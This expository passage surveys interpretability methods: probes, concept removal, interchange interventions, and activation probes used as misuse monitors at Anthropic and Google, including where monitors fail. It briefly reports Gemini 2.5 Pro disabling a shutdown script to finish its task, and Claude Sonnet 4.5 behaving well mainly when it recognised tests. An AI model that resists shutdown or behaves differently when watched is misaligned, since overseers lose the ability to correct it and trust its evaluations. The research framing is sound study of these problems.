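The share also becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. The control probe for education was four points less accurate than the floor, and its normalised score was −1.17. Garg sensibly compares raw accuracies in such cases, but the normalised score is still least reliable where a high floor makes a correction most needed.

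No choice of floor or ceiling can show that the network uses what the probe finds. A higher share of headroom only makes the probe's correlation harder to explain by simple inputs. Garg presents the method as a step to take before an intervention, to establish how much a score could show. Marcus had objected to the geography study on similar grounds in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results, but he denied that something which correlates with space or time must represent it.

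## The view that the network must use the concept

A probe can find information that the studied network never uses. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs, and the usual losses do not penalise extra information that leaves the outputs unchanged. A network that classifies film reviews might encode whether a review is in the past tense simply because reviews differ in that way. A tense probe would then score well above any sensible baseline, although erasing the tense from the activations would not change any classification. Researchers who want to explain a network's behaviour therefore count an auxiliary model as a success only if intervening on what it found changes the network's output in the way they would expect if the network used the concept.

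### Information that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a property could not help them, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of unfiltered pairs. They then fitted probes using sentences in both tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

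These are the probes' accuracies, in percent, on an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on unfiltered pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The rule for picking past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs probably got through the filter. But a few such pairs can hardly explain scores this close.

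Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had trained beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started the embeddings from random values and used the full training set, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant barely changed that accuracy.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task where they knew exactly what information the network needed. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at a random later position in half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but kept less information about the "c". The researchers concluded that networks can encode properties incidentally, and that a probe's failure may therefore be more informative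 than its success.

### Amnesic probing

If a network uses a property, removing the property from its activations should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which gives the same probe score for every input.
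3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.

Deleting so many directions could by itself damage the network's word predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also tested deleting an equal number of random directions. In a second control, they attached the correct label of the property to each altered activation and retrained the word-prediction layer. This should repair the damage if the procedure removed only that property.

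The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where activations have 768 dimensions. BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word to predict, and it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed | Words, label given back |
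|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

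The clearest results are for parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no damage, even though a probe could tell where phrases start and end much better than chance, so BERT's last step evidently did not depend on that information. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the predictions.

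Elazar and colleagues reported that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for the task. The rank correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. But six properties are too few to rule out a relation, and the result depends on how we measure the effect. If we subtract the accuracy loss from random directions, the rank correlation in their table is about 0.58, which is also compatible with chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one case is enough to show that a concept can be easy to decode and unused at that point.

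Removing a property from the last layer only tests whether the network uses it just before the output. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, predictions worsened most for removals around the middle of the network, though the loss was small for the starts of phrases. But removal only deletes what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if removing a property from an early layer has no effect on the predictions, the network may still use that property.

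### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Removing a property tests whether the network needs it, which is only one possible meaning of "using" a concept. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice both are matters of degree, which formulas make explicit.

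Let $h$ be the activation at some layer and $r$ the rest of the network, so that $r(h)$ is the output. Suppose an auxiliary model points to a part $S$ of the activation as the place that holds concept $z$. Let $h_{-S}$ be the activation without that part, and let $A$ be the network's accuracy on its task. Then

$$\text{necessity} = A\big(r(h)\big) - A\big(r(h_{-S})\big).$$

To test sufficiency, the investigator takes a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ with a different value of the concept. She copies $S$ from the source's activation into the base's, which gives $h_{b \leftarrow s}$. If $y(b, z_s)$ is the correct output for the base with the source's value of the concept, then

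$$\text{sufficiency} = \Pr\big[\,r(h_{b \leftarrow s}) = y(b, z_s)\,\big].$$

This is weaker than the definition in words, because the rest of the base's activation stays in place and may contribute.

Specificity is the requirement that the intervention leave everything else alone. Barez and colleagues give no formula for it in their summary of causal inference, but a natural one uses a set $X_0$ of inputs whose correct output does not depend on the concept:

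$$\text{specificity} = \Pr_{x \in X_0}\big[\,r(\tilde h) = r(h)\,\big],$$

where $\tilde h$ is the activation after the intervention.

These three quantities can disagree. If a network stores a concept twice and either copy is enough, removing one copy has no effect, so the necessity of each is zero. Deleting an entire layer gives high necessity for almost any behaviour but very low specificity. Giving the label back, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a rough check on specificity. For grammatical relations, this restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the removal must have taken out other useful information.

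### Swapping part of an activation

Researchers call the swap in the sufficiency test an interchange intervention. They use it to check alignment maps, which link the variables of a hypothesised algorithm to parts of the activation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Take a small network that receives three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs $(a+b)\,c$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $a+b$ and then multiplies the result by $c$. Its hidden activation consists of

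$$h_1 = a+b+c, \qquad h_2 = a+b-c, \qquad h_3 = a,$$

and its output is $(h_1^2 - h_2^2)/4$, which equals $(a+b)\,c$. None of the three hidden numbers is $a+b$, so the alignment map has to rewrite the activation with a reversible function:

$$\phi(h) = \left(\frac{h_1+h_2}{2},\; \frac{h_1-h_2}{2},\; h_3\right) = (a+b,\; c,\; a).$$

The base input is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the source input is $(4, 1, 2)$. She maps the activations for both inputs, replaces the base's coordinate for $a+b$ with the source's, maps the result back and runs the rest of the network.

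| Activation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Source | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Base with the source's $a+b$ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ | 7 | 0 | 1 | 12.25 |
| Base with the source's $h_3$ | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

With $a+b$ set to 5 and $c$ still at 3, the algorithm predicts 15, which matches the network's output. Swapping $h_1$ alone gives a number that the algorithm never predicts. The last row shows idle information. A probe can read $a$ perfectly from $h_3$, but the output stays at 9, whereas it would change to $(4+2) \times 3 = 18$ if the network used $h_3$ as its record of $a$.

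The choice of pairs affects the score. If two inputs have the same value of $a+b$, the algorithm predicts no change, and swapping an irrelevant part of the activation will pass the test. The investigator therefore needs many pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change.

In a real network, nobody knows the alignment map in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, learns one. It rotates the activation space, performs swaps in the rotated coordinates, compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. To swap along a single direction $v$ of length 1, it computes

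$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v .$$

Unlike a probe, which is trained to match labels, this auxiliary model is trained to control the network's output. That training should exclude information the network doesn't use, but the search can also find any direction that controls the output, even one the network doesn't normally use.

### Removal guided by a probe

Amnesic probing depends on probes to decide what to remove. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof assumed that training maximizes the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. Logistic regression also tends towards the maximum-margin boundary when a plane can separate the classes.

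For example, suppose each activation consists of a profession feature, whose sign gives the person's profession, and a gender feature, which is positive for women and negative for men. The data contain women at $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$, and men at $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -3)$ and $(-1, -3)$. A probe that uses only the gender feature is always right, with a margin of 1. In the hardest cases, where the gender feature is 1 or −1, the profession feature has the same sign. A probe along $(1, 1)$, which uses both features equally, is also always right but has a margin of 1.41, so training favors it.

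Removing that direction turns the woman at $(1, 3)$ into $(-1, 1)$ and the man at $(1, -3)$ into $(2, -2)$. The two have the same profession, but a classifier that uses only the profession feature, and so was unaffected by gender before the removal, now assigns them opposite professions. Gender can still be partly read from the altered activations, so the procedure continues. Since these activations all lie on one line, the next round reduces them all to zero.

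Kumar and colleagues found both effects in trained classifiers. They first trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it and removing it should not have affected them. One classifier had to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeatedly removing the concept reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept correlated with the task label in the data for the probes. On two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

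Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial text task, the concept and the task label agreed in 80% of cases. When accuracy began to drop, changing only the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

Amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that all these classifiers used the concept. Deleting random directions for comparison would not expose the error, because the directions found by the probes do matter more to the task. Restoring the concept's label probably would expose it, since the label can't replace the lost task features. Elazar and colleagues had warned that their probes might rely on correlated features. Kumar and colleagues sensibly recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier first, but this requires a network already known not to use the concept.

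### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Interchange interventions don't need to delete anything, but they can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. For the input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of $h_1$ disconnected because $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the direction of $h_2$ dormant because $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

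Suppose we now swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The base activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the source activation is $(5, 0, 5)$. They differ along $v$ by $4/\sqrt 2$, all of it due to $h_1$. Adding that difference along $v$ increases both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2, so the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output that swapping $h_3$ would give, even though $h_3$ has not changed. The swap uses the difference in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to change $h_2$, which affects the output but is normally inactive.

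Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which it should complete with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had already found that the network keeps track of which name came first, and that the MLP (the small multilayer network) in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output.

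Their main measure is the fraction by which the swap reduces the difference in raw scores between the correct and the incorrect name. A value above 100% means that the network now tends to give the wrong name the higher score. The last column gives the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network predicts the wrong name.

| What is swapped | Share of score difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
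|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that can't influence the output by itself. The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected in this way, and such directions should be common. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a successful use of the method.

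Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next step ignores, so it is unreasonable to expect a good direction to have no disconnected part. They apply the check from the table to $h_3$ in the copying network. Without its disconnected part, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ shrinks to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that a swap along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The check would then reject the one direction that both sides agree carries the signal.

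That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a swap along the whole line the vector spans. With a vector of length 1 on that line, the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction passes too, because its connected part lies on the same line. The copying network has only one output number, so the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones there. It did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

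The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues count an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and say they routinely see much higher values. They also point out that a swap can remove half of the score difference without changing any predictions, for instance if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average score difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together would change the prediction.

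Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall, but they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts, and that its success supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". A learned direction, like a probe, needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it.

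Both groups found a good direction for name order in the residual stream at layer 8 and, measured by interchange accuracy, almost nothing in the MLP. Both also expect directions with large disconnected parts to be common. They disagree about whether we learn something about the network from a swap that works through such a part. If the aim is to explain what the network does on ordinary inputs, Makelov and colleagues have the better case, since the swap produces activations that ordinary inputs do not.

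### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, but by definition an alignment map only has to be reversible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models under ordinary conditions. Another is that for every possible output, there is some activation from which the rest of the network produces it.

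Roughly, a sufficiently powerful map can work out the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it and store each variable in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map finds an activation from which the network produces the output that the algorithm requires. The map has then done all the computing, much as a strong enough probe contains the key in the encrypted film review example. Tiago Pimentel, who had argued for using the strongest probe, co-wrote the paper.

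In the experiments, maps of practical size could already do this. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on networks with random weights. Interchange accuracy was above 80% on a task of deciding whether two pairs either both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. It reached 100% for randomly initialised language models on the kind of name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. The smallest Pythia models can't solve this task even after training, but Sutter and colleagues could still align them with an algorithm that solves it.

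Researchers who use interventions therefore still have to decide how powerful an auxiliary model may be. Restricting alignment maps to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly and will miss any stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. However, they found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on the name task. Researchers could therefore use an untrained copy of the network as a baseline for alignment maps, as Zhang and Bowman did for probes.

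### Three criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long distinguished a state that merely correlates with something from one that represents it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies three criteria from that literature to neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property (Information), if the network uses that information to perform its task (Use), and if the pattern could in principle get the property wrong for some input (Misrepresentation). Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

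A probe tests Information. To test Use, Harding proposes ablating the information and checking whether task performance suffers, which is the idea behind amnesic probing.

Misrepresentation matters because researchers often want to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. For that explanation to be true, the activation must be able to represent "verb" even when the word is a noun. Harding would test the explanation with a second intervention, which corrects the activation so that it represents "noun". If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

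An interchange intervention provides evidence of Use. It also provides some evidence of Misrepresentation, because it inserts a false value and shows that the network's output changes to match. But it doesn't show that the network ever makes that mistake without intervention. To test that, an investigator has to start from the network's own errors and correct them, which none of the experiments described above did. Harding's two interventions also rely on probes to decide what to ablate or correct, so a probe that mixes gender with profession would distort their results as it does those of amnesic probing.

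## The view that practical use decides

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. If a probe on the chatbot's activations detects such requests accurately, the company has little reason to care whether the chatbot itself uses the direction the probe found. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability take the same view of auxiliary models in general, and judge each one by how well it does a job compared with the simplest alternative.

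### The argument for practical tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the fullest statement of this view in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. It picks a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress on the larger problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or fitting a probe, and develops something more complex only if these fail.

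The argument rests largely on the team's own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Looking back, the team could not say how low the error had to be or what lowering it would achieve. It learned more from practical tests. In one, probes on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not work better than other probes on new kinds of data. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for. When a researcher already knows what she wants to study, it advises building a labelled dataset instead.

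One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations for this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

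In another example, the method that worked best did not use activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field and characterise it by its proxy tasks and safety interventions. Another orientation, ambitious interpretability, aims to understand the network's mechanisms completely.

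### Monitors that reuse activations

Monitoring for misuse suits the pragmatic standard because the job is clear and a probe has strong competitors. The obvious competitor is a second language model that classifies every request, which works but takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's first system of this kind increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

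A probe requires almost no extra computation, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic had already compared probes with separate language models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The team trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The separate models were fine-tuned versions of smaller models from the same family as the chatbot. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, many of kinds that did not appear in training.

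| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the chatbot's | Performance on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the chatbot with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a small model costing 25% |
| Linear probe after an added question about the prompt | 3% | Between small models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, highest running average over tokens | 0.1% | Between small models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, plain average over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a small model costing 0.6% |

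The costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

For this comparison, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale so that the lowest rates count as much as the higher ones. They did not use the ordinary AUC because nine tenths of that area comes from false-alarm rates above 10%, at which a monitor would be useless. Validation loss would also have misled them, because the partly retrained models had a much higher loss on the familiar synthetic data than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test set.

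### When harmful requests are rare

Low false-alarm rates matter because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of those and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags (the monitor's precision) is

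$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, 98.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the real traffic, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. Accuracy is not a useful measure for a concept this rare, because a rule that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time, more often than the monitor.

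A company can live with many false alarms if a flag only triggers a closer look. In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious requests to an expensive one. Since harmful requests add almost nothing to the total, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost from the harmless ones:

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the chatbot, the second stage costs as much as the chatbot and the probe passes on 5% of harmless requests, the cascade costs 5.1%. In their tests, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone and performed about as well.

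### What long prompts did to the probes

The most detailed public comparison is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data combined ordinary traffic, harmful requests labelled by security experts, harmless security questions that resemble them, and synthetic multi-turn conversations. All the training prompts were fairly short, but some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens because they combined a short request with whole code repositories.

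The competitors were three Gemini models with a prompt asking them to classify the request. All figures are percentages:

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
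| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 1.88 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 0.0 | 21.93 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |

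On short prompts, the linear probe that took a plain average of its token scores was only somewhat worse than the language models, but on long ones it missed 99.13% of the harmful requests. It missed them because the many harmless tokens diluted the average. Suppose a probe gives each harmless token a score of −1 and each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request a score of 5. With 50 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 3. With 900,000, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

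Taking the highest token score instead of the average causes the opposite error, false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single harmless token with a high score, while a harmful passage still scores high.

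Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the running average to handle long inputs, and it did well on their data. On Google's data, it caught nearly all the long harmful requests but also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked better, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training took 22 times the resources.

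Conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns were also difficult. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, even though its training data included such conversations, and Flash missed 13.51%. All the monitors remained vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

The weighted error is meant to reflect Google's priorities. Kramár and colleagues say they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed harmful requests by 5 and false alarms on security questions by 2. But their published errors correspond to a weight of 2 for missed requests. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2%, against 3.1% for Flash and 4.1% for Pro. They also write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, although Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe in their table. The uncertainty is large, so it is safer to conclude that the best probes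 come close to Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

That trade-off can be worthwhile for a company, and the results informed Google's use of probes in its public Gemini products. The selected probe and Flash miss the same share of short harmful requests, but the probe's extra false alarms still matter. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, about 1.3% of the probe's flags on short prompts would be correct, compared with 3.0% of Flash's.

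### Probes with a language model behind them

Both companies got their best results by combining the two kinds of monitor. At Google, a cascade that sent uncertain cases to Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also had a lower error, though the margins of error overlap.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two fine-tuned language models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of a public set of conversations. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain harmful information about weapons, the probe did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

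Averaging the probe's scores with the larger model's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two language models' scores. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger model's than the smaller model's were, so the probe could correct more of the larger model's mistakes.

The final system uses the probe to screen everything and a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to examine what the probe passes on. For those cases it adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the language model's. Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. The paper compares the system with three earlier designs, none of which used probes:

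| System | Cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One model that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system clearly succeeds in keeping the extra computing low. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% of the computing needed to run the chatbot, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The evidence that probes reduce refusals is weaker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but most of that drop had already happened in the designs without probes, and two of those refused less than the final system. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful,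 at most one in five of the final system's refusals would be correct.

### Detecting and steering concepts

A monitor needs one important concept, whereas *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods across many. It tested how well they detect a concept in a text and how well they steer a language model, which means making it bring the concept into its answers, for example by adding a direction to its activations. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which should have favoured the sparse autoencoders.

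For steering, another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A 0 on any point makes the whole score 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly.

Methods that use activations did best at detection, with the difference of means among the strongest. At steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat everything else, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either job. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single direction for both jobs, was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore steer poorly, and the best method by the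 practical standard is different for each job.

The detection results may partly reflect writing style. A version of GPT-4o wrote the texts that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a detector could separate them by recognising which model wrote each one. Wu and colleagues' test set also included harder negative examples, in which GPT-4o used a related word in a different sense, and a detector that relied on style would fail on those.

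Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that AxBench used poor descriptions of the sparse autoencoder features. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. The features steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches, after removing features with little effect on the model's output, whereas AxBench fixes its list of concepts beforehand. Their result shows that some features steer well, but this is of limited use to someone who needs a concept those features don't cover.

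They also suggest that comparing against prompting is unfair because developers train language models to follow instructions, but a pragmatist would see that training as a good reason to use prompts.

Prompting is also an alternative to auxiliary models for changing what a language model learns. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the answers to 5% of the prompts in the training data, so that the preferred answers displayed an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. One remedy subtracts a concept detector's score $s$ from the reward $r$ that training tries to raise, giving $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another adds an instruction to show the trait during training, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction and stops showing it when the instruction is removed. Both remedies substantially reduced the trait.

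### What a useful probe leaves unexplained

Critics of the practical standard object that a probe's usefulness is little evidence of what the network represents. The most successful monitors illustrate the problem. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer at once, so it can't show where the network represents harmfulness. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs with a language model, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design it found performed about as well as the best ones made by hand, but its complicated mechanism for combining token scores doesn't explain how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

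A useful probe may also rely on surface cues. Garg found that a classifier based on word counts predicted the attributes of a chatbot's users about as well as probes did. Neither Google's nor Anthropic's main comparison includes such a classifier, although it would be the simplest alternative to a probe.

The standard needs labels too. Google relied on security experts for them, and Anthropic used language models to generate examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Labels can be cheap, but only for a concept that someone already has in mind. In AxBench, the 144 training examples for each concept cost less than a cent.

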